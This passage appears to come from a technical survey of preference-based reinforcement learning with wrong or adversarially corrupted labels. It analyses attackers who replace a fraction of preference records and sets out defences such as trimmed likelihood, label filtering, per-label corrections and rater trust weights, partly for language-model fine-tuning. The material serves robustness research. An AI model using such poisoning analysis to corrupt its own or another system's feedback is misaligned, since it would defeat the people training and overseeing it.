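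The method, an actor–critic algorithm called OPAC, repeats two steps. The critic finds a reward and a value function that fit the labels and the recorded transitions but rate the current policy as low as possible relative to the recorded actions. The policy then shifts probability towards actions that the critic rates highly. The final output follows one policy from training, chosen at random, for the whole episode.

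The other conditions are that the return is a sum of per-step rewards, that the reward class contains the true reward, that the value functions are rich enough to represent one step of planning under every candidate reward, and that the ranker follows a logistic model with a fixed temperature. Ren and Xie treat the comparison model's constants as fixed, although these depend on the range of returns, which is 0 to H. The constants probably contain the same dependence on κ that is explicit in the other bounds.

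The condition on the data policy is the most likely to fail in practice. Many offline datasets pool several controllers. In the broken-leg dataset, for example, half the walks come from a left-then-right controller and half from a right-then-left one. Real gaits also alternate legs.

The advantage over trajectory coverage is also smaller than the two ratios suggest. If the data come from choosing between two actions at random for 20 steps in a single state, the trajectory ratio is about a million and C_sa is 2. But the coefficient C in FREEHAND's guarantee depends on the reward class, and if returns are sums over steps, C² is only 10. The ratio of a million applies when the return can be any function of the trajectory. The new result makes the improvement systematic without requiring a search over all history-dependent policies.

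Ren and Xie prove that the factor H² is unavoidable when the learner observes a numerical score for each whole trajectory instead of a preference, even with deterministic transitions and C_sa at most 2. Reaching accuracy ε then takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, whereas the known lower bound with a reward at every step is H³/ε². The extra factor of H comes from reducing a whole episode to one number.

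The additive return matters as well. If the expert cares only whether every step succeeded, the hard case resembles a combination lock with two settings per digit, where nearly all recorded trajectories fail and comparing two failures reveals nothing. Ren and Xie prove that any offline learner that sees only success or failure has an expected loss of at least (1 − n·2^(1−H))/4 in some such problem with n trajectories of H steps, again with C_sa at most 2. Getting the expected loss below 1/8 takes more than 260,000 trajectories for 20 steps and 270 billion for 40. Learning from preference labels can't be easier, because a learner that knew which trajectories succeeded could generate the labels itself.

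### Versions that can run

FREEHAND's third step is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues propose replacing the confidence set with a penalty, so that the learner solves

max over π, min over r: J(π; r) − E_ref[r] − β·(log-likelihood of the labels under r).

The policy and the reward model can then be neural networks trained with alternating gradient steps. The reward model's updates lower its scores on the current policy's trajectories and raise them on the reference trajectories, and the weight β controls how far this can worsen its fit to the labels. This is easy to implement, but the statistical guarantee assumes an exact solution of the max–min problem, which gradient steps on two networks don't provide.

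*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) also treats the problem as a game between a policy and a model, and proves a sample bound without explicitly constructing a confidence set. The bound still relies on trajectory coverage. OPAC belongs to the same family of methods, but its critic has to find the exact minimum over value functions and rewards, so the theorem would again not cover a neural implementation.

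### Fitting the reward to corrupted rankings

All of these guarantees assume that the link function describes every label. Mandal and colleagues instead let an attacker inspect the dataset and replace a fraction ε of the records. In the July 2026 version of the paper, their algorithms assume a linear Markov decision process with d known features.

The reward fit uses trimmed maximum likelihood. The learner looks for the weights θ and the subset of (1 − ε)N records that together give the highest likelihood, so it may ignore the records that fit worst. Finding the exact optimum is hard in general, and Mandal and colleagues use an alternating procedure:

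1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Keep the (1 − ε)N records that are most probable under the current weights.
3. Refit the weights to these records by ordinary maximum likelihood, with a limit on their length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood improves by less than ε².

Each round raises the likelihood by at least ε², so the procedure stops after on the order of L/ε² rounds, where L bounds the length of a trajectory's feature vector. It reaches an approximate stationary point, which is enough for the theorem. When the weights are zero, every label has probability 1/2, so the first subset is arbitrary.

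Alternating alone handles only altered labels. An attacker who can also alter trajectories may create extreme feature differences that dominate the fit. The learner therefore first robustly estimates the covariance of the feature differences from a separate part of the data, uses this estimate to rescale the features, and removes outliers.

Trimming has a drawback that doesn't show up in the orders of magnitude. Suppose a ranker with c = 1 compares the same pair 1,000 times, and the learner discards the 50 least likely labels. The table gives the estimated gap in return for typical data. "No limit" means that only the bound on the weights keeps the estimate finite.

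| What the attacker does | True gap 2, plain fit | True gap 2, trimmed | True gap 5, plain fit | True gap 5, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | no limit |
| Turns 50 wins into losses | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Turns up to 50 losses into wins | 2.6 | 3.9 | no limit | no limit |

Trimming works well against false labels that contradict an obvious comparison, the attack it seems designed for. But genuine upsets are also improbable, so the trimmed fit discards them too and overstates the gap. An attacker who removes upsets can exploit this.

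The error is roughly proportional to ε even without trimming. One record can change the gradient of the log-likelihood by at most the length of its feature difference. So if features are bounded and the data vary in every direction, a fraction ε of bad records shifts the plain maximum-likelihood estimate by an amount proportional to ε. The trimmed and plain fits differ in the constants, and the table shows that either can be better.

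### From the corrupted fit to a policy

The attacker may also have altered the recorded transitions, so a robust reward estimate isn't enough. If the attacker rewrites falls as successful long steps, a learner with the correct reward will still overvalue long steps. The learner therefore passes the estimated reward to an offline learning algorithm that tolerates corrupted data. Mandal and colleagues use an existing one, R-LSVI, which works backwards through the time steps with robust regression.

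They combine the two parts differently depending on coverage. If the data vary in every feature direction, the estimated weights are close to the true ones, and one call to R-LSVI with the estimated reward is enough. The fraction of corrupted records must be at most ξ/5, where ξ measures how much the data vary in the least covered direction.

With weaker coverage the weights can be far off in some directions, so the learner returns to pessimism. It keeps all weights whose average log-likelihood per label is within

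6εH√d + 2(d/N)·log(HN/δ)

of the trimmed fit. The second term vanishes as data accumulate, but the first does not, so the set never shrinks to a point. Within it, the learner looks for the reward under which the best policy gains least over the reference behaviour. This is a convex problem, because the best achievable return is a maximum of linear functions of the weights, and the learner can approach the minimum by moving the weights downhill.

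The downhill direction is hard to find because R-LSVI returns a policy and an estimate of its value, but no gradient. The learner can estimate the gradient by calling R-LSVI at many randomly perturbed weights and comparing the values. Dividing small differences by the size of the perturbation amplifies R-LSVI's error, which is of order √ε, so the final bound is of order ε^(1/4).

Mandal and colleagues therefore design an offline learner that also returns the gradient. The gradient of the best achievable return is the average feature vector of the best policy, and the method estimates this vector from a linear programme, using robust averages instead of ordinary ones. This reduces the order to √ε.

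| Coverage assumption | Bound on the suboptimality gap | Effect of halving ε on the leading term | Calls to the offline learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every feature direction varies (ξ) | (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ · ε^(1−o(1)) | Divides it by nearly 2 | 1 |
| Relative condition number (α): the data vary wherever the target does | H²dκ√(αε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(αε)^(1/4) | Divides it by 1.19 | H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ |
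| Generalised coverage ratio (ν): the target's average features are well represented | νκH²d^(3/2)√ε | Divides it by 1.41 | 1/(εν) |

Uniform coverage is clearly the strongest condition, but Mandal and colleagues note that the relative condition number and the generalised coverage ratio are not directly comparable, so the rows don't form a simple scale of decreasing coverage. Their √ε result also assumes a bounded relative condition number for the reward estimate, so the better rate comes from this extra condition as well as from the better algorithm.

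### What the bounds imply

More data doesn't remove the error caused by corruption. The bounds hold once N is large enough for the statistical error to fall below the corruption error, which takes on the order of 1/ε² pairs, or 1/ε³ for the ε^(1/4) bound. After that, only a smaller ε helps, and under weak coverage it helps slowly. Halving a loss of order ε^(1/4) requires reducing the corrupted fraction to a sixteenth of its original value.

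Some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. Suppose one pair in ten compares hopping with walking, and the attacker may change 1% of all labels. If hopping wins 60% of its comparisons, the attacker can bring this down to 50%, and if it wins 40%, the attacker can bring it up to 50%. The learner sees an even split in both cases, so it can't tell whether hopping is 0.41 better or 0.41 worse, and it loses at least 0.2 on average in one of them. In general, the minimum loss is about 2ε/p for small ε/p, where ε is the share of labels the attacker may change and p is the share of pairs that show the behaviour. Once ε reaches p/2, the attacker can hide a gap of any size.

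The floor is proportional to ε, so the bound under uniform coverage has nearly the best possible order. It is less clear whether the weaker bounds do too. According to Mandal and colleagues, a bounded relative condition number is enough for a √ε bound with numerical rewards, so the ε^(1/4) for rankings may be due only to the missing gradient.

The constants are large. Here ε^(1−o(1)) means ε·exp(√log(1/ε)), which is 0.085 at ε = 1%, and halving ε from there divides it by 1.7 instead of 2. The full theorem under uniform coverage also has a factor of e^(2L), which the summary of the bounds omits. A trajectory's feature vector can be as long as √H, which makes this factor about 7,700 for H = 20.

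Suppose H = 20, d = 10, and ν, κ and the hidden constant are all 1. The √ε bound is then smaller than the largest possible return only when fewer than one record in 400,000 is corrupt. These results therefore show that a guarantee exists and how it scales, but not that a dataset with 5% bad labels is safe to use.

The confidence set has a similar problem. With 20 steps, 10 features and ε = 1%, its corruption term is 3.8. A reward of zero everywhere gives each ordering of a pair probability 1/2, and its average log-likelihood is never more than 0.69 below that of the trimmed fit. The set therefore contains the zero reward unless ε is below about 0.18%. No policy gains anything over the reference under the zero reward, so it is also the least favourable reward in the set. Every policy is optimal for it, so the last step of the algorithm relies only on the offline learner's own pessimism.

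The ε^(1/4) method also requires an impractical amount of computation. With the same numbers, it needs about nine trillion calls to R-LSVI, ignoring constant factors.

### How restrictive the assumptions are

As printed, the uniform coverage condition can't hold in the theorem's setting. In a linear Markov decision process, the next-state probabilities for any state and action add up to 1, so some fixed combination of the features equals 1 for every state and action. This combination cancels in the difference between any two trajectories of equal length, so no dataset of pairs can vary in that direction, and ξ is always zero. That direction corresponds to adding a constant to every reward in a step, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. Restricting the condition to the remaining directions would probably repair the theorem.

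The assumption that features are known excludes most practical systems, in which a neural network learns the features. Mandal and colleagues think the method for uniform coverage could extend to general function classes by using newer corruption-robust learners. The pessimistic methods depend on the best return being convex in the reward weights, which is not true for neural reward models. Returns that depend on the whole trajectory, which FREEHAND allows, would also need a different approach.

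The learner must also know ε, or an upper bound on it, because ε sets both the number of discarded records and the width of the confidence set. With an upper bound the guarantee still holds, but the error scales with the bound instead of the true rate. In the table above, discarding 5% of clean labels turns a gap of 2 into 2.5. If the learner sets ε too low, the extra false records stay in the fit. Repeated judgements of the same pair can show how often rankers contradict themselves, but not whether an attacker has changed records systematically.

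The assumption of a logistic link with a known temperature also matters. Trimming discards labels that are improbable under this link, so it treats a ranker who makes more careless errors than the model allows like an attacker. In principle the corruption model covers these errors, because its definition of corruption includes random flips. But if 10% of labels are flipped, ε must be at least 10%, which is far outside the range where the bounds are informative. A correction for a known flip rate would handle the same flips without any permanent loss, so the corruption model is a poor choice for errors whose form the learner knows.

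Experiments don't yet fill the gap. Mandal and colleagues mention only preliminary simulations, on a grid world with linear rewards, and leave tests on language models to future work.

### Corruption during online learning

A learner that chooses its own comparisons doesn't need a coverage assumption, but an attacker who controls B labels can still make a good policy look bad. The learner may then avoid that policy for about B rounds, so we should expect regret at least proportional to B.

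Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, come close to this limit. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a situation, proposes two options and receives one label, so there are no sequences of actions. Their algorithm estimates linear rewards by weighted maximum likelihood. It gives less weight to comparisons in directions where the estimate is still uncertain, because a false label distorts the estimate most there. Its regret over T rounds is of order κ(d√T + dB), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a nearly matching lower bound.

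The two terms are separate, so corruption doesn't slow the learning from uncorrupted labels. If B stays below about √T, the attack adds no more regret than ordinary learning does. For a million rounds, that limit is about 1,000 false labels. If the attacker changes a fixed share ε of the labels, however, the regret grows in proportion to T, with an average loss of order κdε per round. This loss is linear in ε, as it is offline under uniform coverage.

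The comparable results that Mandal and colleagues list for sequential problems use numerical rewards. Some methods tolerate corruption in up to about a 1/√T fraction of episodes, the same 1,000 in a million, and a policy-gradient method tolerates a constant fraction.

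## Training methods that detect or discount wrong labels

The corruption guarantees in the previous section apply only when the features are known, and they are informative only when very few labels are wrong. Researchers who train neural reward models therefore use simpler procedures that remove suspect labels or limit their influence. Most of these procedures modify PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm that uses every label as given. PEBBLE first explores without labels, then alternates between fitting a reward model and training the policy.

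No method in this section comes with a proof that its policy converges when labels are wrong. RIME (which drops and reverses labels), R³M (which adds a correction to each label) and TriTrust-PBRL (which weights the rankers) each have theorems about one component. A simple identity also justifies using symmetric losses when every label is equally likely to be flipped. The evidence for TREND, label mixing and SARA is experimental.

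### Dropping and reversing labels

RIME uses the reward model's own surprise as its signal. If the model gives a label probability p, the label's loss is −ln p. At each update of the reward model, Cheng and colleagues apply three rules:

1. Keep the label if its loss is below a threshold τ.
2. Reverse it if its loss is above 3 ln 10 ≈ 6.9, which means that p is below 0.1%.
3. Drop it otherwise.

The threshold changes during training:

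τ = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + β·s.

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1, so the filter accepts more labels at first. The first two terms come from a theorem. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives each one a probability of at least e^(−ρ). The reversed label then has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its loss is at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

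This separates correct from reversed labels only if ρ is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Below that value, the reward model gives every correct label a probability above one half, so it already orders every pair correctly. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches such a model.

RIME also uses a warm start, because a poor initial reward model selects labels poorly. During PEBBLE's label-free phase, the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. RIME trains the reward model to imitate this artificial reward and keeps that model for the main phase. The warm start also prevents a sudden drop in performance when the agent switches to the learned reward.

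Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on three locomotion and three robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. A scripted ranker compared the true returns and then flipped up to 30% of the labels. Averaged over five flip rates, RIME raised the success rate from 50% to 86% on pressing a button and from 19% to 52% on sweeping a ball into a hole. On a running task, it scored about the same as PEBBLE (602 and 605).

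Both methods received more labels at higher flip rates. When Cheng and colleagues kept the number of labels at its minimum, RIME's advantage at 30% flips was less consistent:

| Task at 30% flips, fewest labels | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (return) | 230 | 493 |
| Four-legged walking (return) | 125 | 117 |
| Button press (success) | 18% | 39% |
| Hammering (success) | 16% | 2% |

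The warm start accounts for part of RIME's gain. On two-legged walking with 10% of labels flipped, PEBBLE scored 749, RIME's filter without the warm start scored 688, and the full method scored 909. RIME also beat PEBBLE on this task when no labels were wrong (959 against 877), so the difference between the two methods doesn't measure noise removal alone.

RIME failed on two-legged walking when 45% of labels were flipped, and on running when 40% were. Extra labels helped less than expected. By the 1/(1 − 2f)² rule, where f is the fraction of labels flipped, a majority vote needs four times as many labels at 40% flips as at 30%. But on the walking task, RIME scored 555 with 10,000 labels at 40% flips and 741 with only 1,000 labels at 30%. The filter or the network therefore probably limited performance, rather than the amount of information in the labels.

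Five students without robotics training each gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward, but RIME still learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. RIME failed on the running task when 40% of labels were flipped at random, so the students' disagreements were probably not random. Some may have come from pairs of similar quality, or from a different idea of a good backflip.

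### Three models that select labels for each other

A reward model that filters its own training labels can reinforce its mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models that filter labels for one another. In each batch, every model selects the 60% of labels on which its loss is smallest, and the next model in a circle trains on them. The models differ only in their initial weights and the order in which they see the data.

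TREND also gives the learner one to three expert demonstrations. The policy first imitates them, and imitation remains part of its objective during later training. The demonstrations add information that doesn't depend on the rankings.

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three robot-arm tasks with 20% to 40% of labels flipped and five runs per setting. With 40% flipped, TREND succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on every task. On the button task at that rate, PEBBLE failed completely, label selection alone reached about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%, so the demonstration contributed at least as much as the selection. On the hammer task, letting each model select its own labels worked better than PEBBLE but worse than the circular exchange.

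The exchange raised the share of correct labels from 60% to about 80% in the hammer test, so out of every 100 labels, the models kept about 48 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The selected labels would be about five times as useful as the full set for judging close pairs if the remaining errors were random, but they are not, because the models kept the wrong labels that agreed with their predictions.

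TREND also worked on one of three tasks with labels from a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. On that task, opening a drawer, 36.4% of the labels were wrong, and TREND still reached about 90% success. An existing method that trains directly on such labels reached about 20%, or 40% with one demonstration. On the other two tasks, up to 50% of the labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

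Small-loss selection relies on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Randomly flipped labels are exceptions, so their loss stays high for a while. But if a ranker always favours the clip with the better ending, the errors form a pattern that all three models can learn, and the wrong labels then have a small loss.

### Correct labels that look wrong

A label that surprises the model may still be correct. In RIME's tests, the filter's threshold τ settled at 0.972 on two-legged walking and 0.711 on the button task, so the filter dropped labels that the model gave a probability below about 38% and 49%, respectively. On the button task, this removed almost every label that contradicted the model.

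If the ranker follows the logistic model with c = 1, no labels are flipped, and the reward model is exactly right, a filter with the 38% threshold still drops every upset on pairs whose returns differ by more than 0.5. For a gap of 1, that is 27% of the labels. As with trimmed likelihood, losing these genuine upsets inflates the estimated gap, but here no remaining label limits how large it can grow.

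This drawback doesn't appear in the tests of RIME and TREND because their scripted ranker errs only by flipping labels. Any label that contradicts the true reward is therefore wrong, and removing it loses nothing.

Rare behaviour creates a worse problem. Suppose the walking robot's reward model, trained almost entirely on steps, scores a hopping walk 1 lower than short steps, but hopping wins 70% of these comparisons. The model gives each label in favour of hopping a probability of 27%, so the filter drops those labels and keeps the 30% that favour short steps. The model then trains only on labels that confirm its mistake, and collecting more labels doesn't help. RIME's early leniency reduces this risk for behaviour that appears early, but a policy often discovers good behaviour late, when the threshold is strictest.

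TREND always discards the 40% of each batch that its models predict least well, even when every label is correct. Huang and colleagues advise setting this share according to the estimated rate of correct labels, but the learner usually doesn't know that rate.

There is some evidence of this drawback on real labels. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on human preferences and tested a filter that kept only pairs with a large enough predicted reward difference. Filtering raised the model's win rate against a reference model from 57.7% to 62.6% on summaries but lowered it from 59.9% to 55.1% on dialogue. A learner could check for this drawback by requesting new labels for a sample of the dropped pairs.

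### Limiting the influence of each label

Bukharin and colleagues' own method, R³M, keeps every label but gives each one a correction. Let Δ be the predicted return of the trajectory the ranker preferred, minus that of the other. The method fits the reward and a correction δ for each label by minimising

−log σ(Δ + δ) + λ|δ|,

where the penalty λ, between 0 and 1, keeps most corrections at zero. For a fixed reward, the best correction is

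δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − Δ, 0).

In ordinary maximum likelihood, a label's influence on the reward estimate is weighted by 1 − σ(Δ), which approaches 1 when the current estimate strongly contradicts the label. R³M caps this weight at λ, as substituting the best δ into the expression shows. Such a label still has some influence, so enough correct labels about hopping could change the estimate.

The cap distorts the estimates when the labels are clean. With λ = 0.5 and unlimited labels from a logistic ranker with c = 1, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 1.49. The cap also doesn't fully correct for flipped labels. In the earlier example with 20% flips, plain maximum likelihood estimated the returns 1.5, 2 and 4 as 0.80, 0.99 and 1.32, while R³M with λ = 0.5 estimates them as 1.24, 1.47 and 1.87. For any value of λ, the learner still wrongly prefers a certain 1.5 to an even chance of 4 or 0.

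Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for finitely many states and actions and episodes of one step. With n labels, of which s are corrupted, the squared error of the reward estimate is of order

(s + SA)/(γ²n),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and 1/γ is a version of the curvature constant κ. The error therefore vanishes if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than n. A constant flip rate doesn't meet this condition.

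The theorem also doesn't show that the corrections help, because it sets the penalty so high that the best correction is always zero. Raising δ by one unit adds 1 to the penalty but less than 1 to the label's log-likelihood. R³M then reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood, so the theorem shows that the ordinary fit tolerates a vanishing share of corrupted labels.

The evidence for R³M is therefore experimental. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots under three kinds of scripted error, each at three strengths, with ten runs per setting. R³M had the higher average in all but one of the 27 combinations, although the spreads across runs often overlapped. They chose hyperparameters by the true return, which a learner in practice could not observe. The table shows returns as a share of those achieved with the true reward, in two of the harsher settings.

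| Ranker's errors | Robot | Ordinary fit | R³M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, c = 3 | HalfCheetah | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Logistic, c = 3 | Ant | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 25% of labels reversed, on the most obvious pairs | HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 25% of labels reversed, on the most obvious pairs | Ant | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The gain under logistic errors is odd, because the ordinary fit already uses the correct model there. Perhaps a high temperature shrinks the estimated reward and the cap enlarges it again, making the policy easier to train. When the errors fell on the most obvious pairs, both methods nearly failed.

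On language models, R³M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet judged the answers to 800 prompts per task. The sampling error of each rate is about 1.7 points, so these gains are suggestive but not conclusive. R³M assigned corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, which Bukharin and colleagues interpret as a sign of noisy labels. But some labels would be surprising even if the ranker followed the logistic model exactly.

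### Mixing labels

Heo and colleagues introduced label mixing to preference-based reinforcement learning in 2024. The learner takes two labelled pairs, averages their trajectories with random weights w and 1 − w, and averages the labels with the same weights. The method doesn't try to identify wrong labels, but if one label is wrong, the mixed example is only partly wrong, and its intermediate target doesn't push the model towards an extreme prediction. Mixing also provides new training examples without new labels.

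However, mixing doesn't remove the bias from flips. A flip rate f moves the average label on every pair towards one half, and the average of two such labels moves with it. The method also assumes that averaged trajectories make sense, but the average of a standing robot and a fallen one may be a posture that the robot can't take.

### Symmetric and bounded losses

A loss function can make uniform flips harmless on average. Let ℓ(p, y) be the loss when the model gives trajectory A a probability p of being preferred, with y = 1 if the label favours A and y = 0 otherwise. The loss is symmetric if ℓ(p, 1) + ℓ(p, 0) equals the same constant K for every p. If the ranker's labels are flipped with probability f, the average loss is

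(1 − f)·ℓ(p, y) + f·ℓ(p, 1 − y) = (1 − 2f)·ℓ(p, y) + fK.

If every pair's label is flipped with the same probability f, and f is below 1/2, the flips only multiply the expected loss by 1 − 2f and add a constant, so the best prediction stays the same. If the flip rate varies between pairs, this factor varies too, and some pairs count more than others. The best fit can then change if the model can't fit all pairs perfectly. Pairs with a flip rate above 1/2 contribute to the loss with the opposite sign.

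The absolute error |y − p| is symmetric, with K = 1. The log loss is not, because it has no upper limit.

Symmetric losses don't preserve how much better one trajectory is than another. Suppose A wins a share q of its comparisons with B, and the model predicts that A wins with probability p. The average symmetric loss is then (2q − 1)·ℓ(p, 1) plus a term that doesn't depend on p, where ℓ(p, 1) is the loss when the label says A won. For any q above 1/2, the best prediction is therefore the same extreme value, whether A wins 51% or 99% of the time. These losses are insensitive to flipped labels because they use only which trajectory wins more often. When outcomes are random, they can lead to the wrong policy, as error-free labels can, because neither preserves the size of the difference between trajectories.

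A compromise is to expand the log loss in powers of 1 − p, where p is now the probability the model gives the observed label, and keep only the first few terms. One term gives the absolute error, and infinitely many give the log loss. With four terms, the loss on one label never exceeds about 2.08. If A wins 73% of its comparisons, the prediction that minimizes the average four-term loss is 85%, and at a win rate of 80% or more it is 100%.

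Like filters, these losses give little weight to correct labels that contradict the model's confident predictions. For the absolute error, the gradient with respect to the predicted gap has magnitude p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the label. This is nearly zero when the model is confident that the label is wrong, even if the label is correct.

Cheng and colleagues compared several of these options with 30% of the labels flipped. Label smoothing replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. The method in the fourth row drops high-loss labels, gradually raising the share dropped to 30%, the true flip rate.

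| Change to PEBBLE | Two-legged walking (return) | Four-legged walking (return) | Button press (success) | Hammering (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Log loss with four terms | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| Dropping up to 30% | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

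The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points for RIME on the hammer task. The absolute error did well on the button task, where the scripted labels could reveal only order. Label smoothing didn't help, as theory predicts. Smoothing by this amount has the same effect on the average target as another 5% of flips, so it adds to the bias.

### Scoring by similarity to preferred behaviour

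Similarity as Reward Alignment (SARA), a method from 2025, learns a joint representation of all the preferred trajectories instead of fitting individual pairs, and rewards new behaviour for resembling that representation. One wrong label changes the preferred set only slightly.

The simplest version of this idea subtracts the average features of the rejected trajectories from the average features of the preferred ones. If labels are flipped with probability f < 1/2, a share f of the true winners ends up in the rejected set and the same share of true losers in the preferred set. This multiplies the expected difference between the averages by 1 − 2f but doesn't change its direction. Flips therefore do little damage, and the learner doesn't need to know f.

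The direction may still be wrong, even when every label is correct. For the robot's four walks, the six correct labels give an average difference of 1/3 in short steps and 3/2 in long steps. A long step then seems worth 4.5 short ones instead of 2, so the robot takes only long steps and covers 3.47 metres instead of 3.63. Unlike maximum likelihood, averaging discards which trajectory lost to which, so more labels on these pairs don't correct the error. SARA's learned representation is more flexible than an average, but it too discards part of the pairwise information to gain robustness. The approach also depends on errors being uniform. If most labels on one type of behaviour are wrong, the learner imitates that behaviour too.

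### Learning which rankers to trust

The methods so far judge labels one at a time. When the learner knows who gave each label, it can also judge the rankers. TriTrust-PBRL, which Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, propose, gives each expert k a trust value α_k and assumes

P(expert k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k·(R(A) − R(B))),

where R is a reward model that all experts share. A positive α_k means that the expert's labels count as given, a value near zero means that they are ignored, and a negative value means that they are reversed. The method learns the trust values and the reward together by gradient descent. If an expert's labels agree with the current reward, α_k rises. If they consistently contradict it, α_k falls below zero.

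Reversing the labels of a consistently wrong expert recovers a lot of information. Suppose one of four otherwise equal experts always reports the opposite of his judgement. If a learner ignores who gave each label, 25% of its labels are flipped, and on close pairs they carry a quarter as much information as labels from four reliable experts. A learner that reverses this expert's labels loses nothing. If the fourth expert guesses at random instead, the difference is much smaller: a learner that ignores who gave each label keeps about 56% of the information, and one that knows which expert is guessing keeps 75%.

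The labels alone can't show which experts are reversed, because changing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the label probabilities unchanged. TriTrust-PBRL uses the majority to choose between the two solutions. It starts with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in all experts, so the first updates treat all labels alike and move the reward in the direction most of them support. The trust values then separate according to how well each expert's labels agree with that reward.

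Hosseini and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 200 runs per group of four experts. The method found the correct direction in every run with three reliable experts and one reversed, and in no run with one reliable expert and three reversed. In a test of all possible mixtures of ten experts, it found the correct direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Experts who guessed at random made little difference. When the initial rewards were large and random, however, the method succeeded in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts and one reversed.

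In these tests, every reliable or reversed expert was equally precise and gave the same number of labels, so counting the experts on each side was enough to predict the direction of the first updates. In general, the first updates follow the total signal. For close pairs, each expert contributes to that signal in proportion to the number of labels they give times their precision. If all experts give the same number of labels, one reversed expert with a precision of 1 would outweigh three reliable experts with a precision of 0.2 each, because 3 × 0.2 is less than 1.

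Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine the reward and the trust values up to a shift, a scale and a sign flip common to both. The theorem requires that the compared pairs connect all trajectories, and that shared pairs with different returns connect all experts with nonzero trust. Without shared pairs, one expert might compare only walks and another only hops. If the second expert prefers the longer hop, the labels can't show whether longer hops are better or the expert labels pairs in reverse.

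The theorem describes what could be learned from unlimited labels, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would learn it. In the policy experiments, no two experts labelled the same pair, so the second condition did not hold. The only connection between the experts was the shared reward network, which generalised from one expert's trajectories to another's.

TriTrust-PBRL still worked in those experiments. With three reliable experts and one whose labels were reversed, it reached about 85% success on the ball-sweeping task, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. RIME reached roughly half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate, while PEBBLE and label mixing stayed near zero. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative 570. Its advantage was smaller when the fourth expert guessed at random, as expected from the calculation above. In a walking test with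 500 labels, the return was 533 with two reliable experts, two guessers and one reversed expert. Replacing the reversed expert with a third guesser reduced it to 263. Hosseini and colleagues ran the comparisons between methods ten times and the walking test five times.

A single trust value per expert can't represent someone who judges close pairs well but presses the wrong button in 10% of cases. An expert who reverses labels only some of the time gets a trust value near zero, or slightly above it, so the method mostly discards the useful part of that expert's labels. A single value also can't describe an expert who is reliable about walking but not about hopping. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) address conflicts of this kind by training several reward models and choosing a mixture of them for each trajectory. They report better predictions and policies than with a single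 model, but give no guarantee.

Trust learning can also discount correct labels because they are surprising. If most experts share a bias, such as judging only the end of a clip, the reward model learns that bias. The method then trusts an expert who correctly judges whole clips less, because that expert's labels conflict with the model's predictions. On pairs where the two criteria consistently conflict, the method may even reverse the only correct labels it has.

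## Robustness tests: performance as rankings get worse

Almost every experiment in the previous section used a script that ranks trajectories using the true reward and makes mistakes at a rate the experimenter sets. These tests measure how fast a method's performance falls as the labels get worse. The results depend heavily on which pairs the script misranks, and human rankers disagree with the benchmark reward in ways the scripts may not imitate.

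### How a test works

The usual test has four steps:

1. Take a simulated task that comes with a reward function, and hide that function from the learner.
2. When the learner asks about two clips, let the script compare their true returns, then reverse a set share of its answers.
3. Stop answering once the learner has used a fixed budget of labels.
4. Score the final policy by its average true return over several runs.

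In B-Pref, clips last 50 steps for walking robots and 25 for robot arms, and the number of labels ranges from 500 to 20,000. Lee and colleagues divide the final return of the policy learned from labels by that of a policy trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two returns are equal.

The fixed budget makes the scores harder to interpret because a low score at 40% flips could come from either poor handling of errors or too few labels. By the 1/(1 − 2f)² rule, 1,000 labels with 40% flips carry about as much information as 63 labels with 10% flips. Cheng and colleagues gave their learners more labels at higher flip rates, while other researchers keep the number constant.

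"Error rate" also has several meanings. It can be the share of labels that the script reverses or the share of pairs in the wrong order in a ranking. For a logistic ranker, it isn't a fixed number. B-Pref's stochastic teacher has β = 1 in every task, but reward scales differ between tasks, so the teacher errs more often in some than in others. Lee and colleagues dealt with this for the teachers that skip pairs or call them equal by raising their thresholds with the current policy's return, but they left β fixed.

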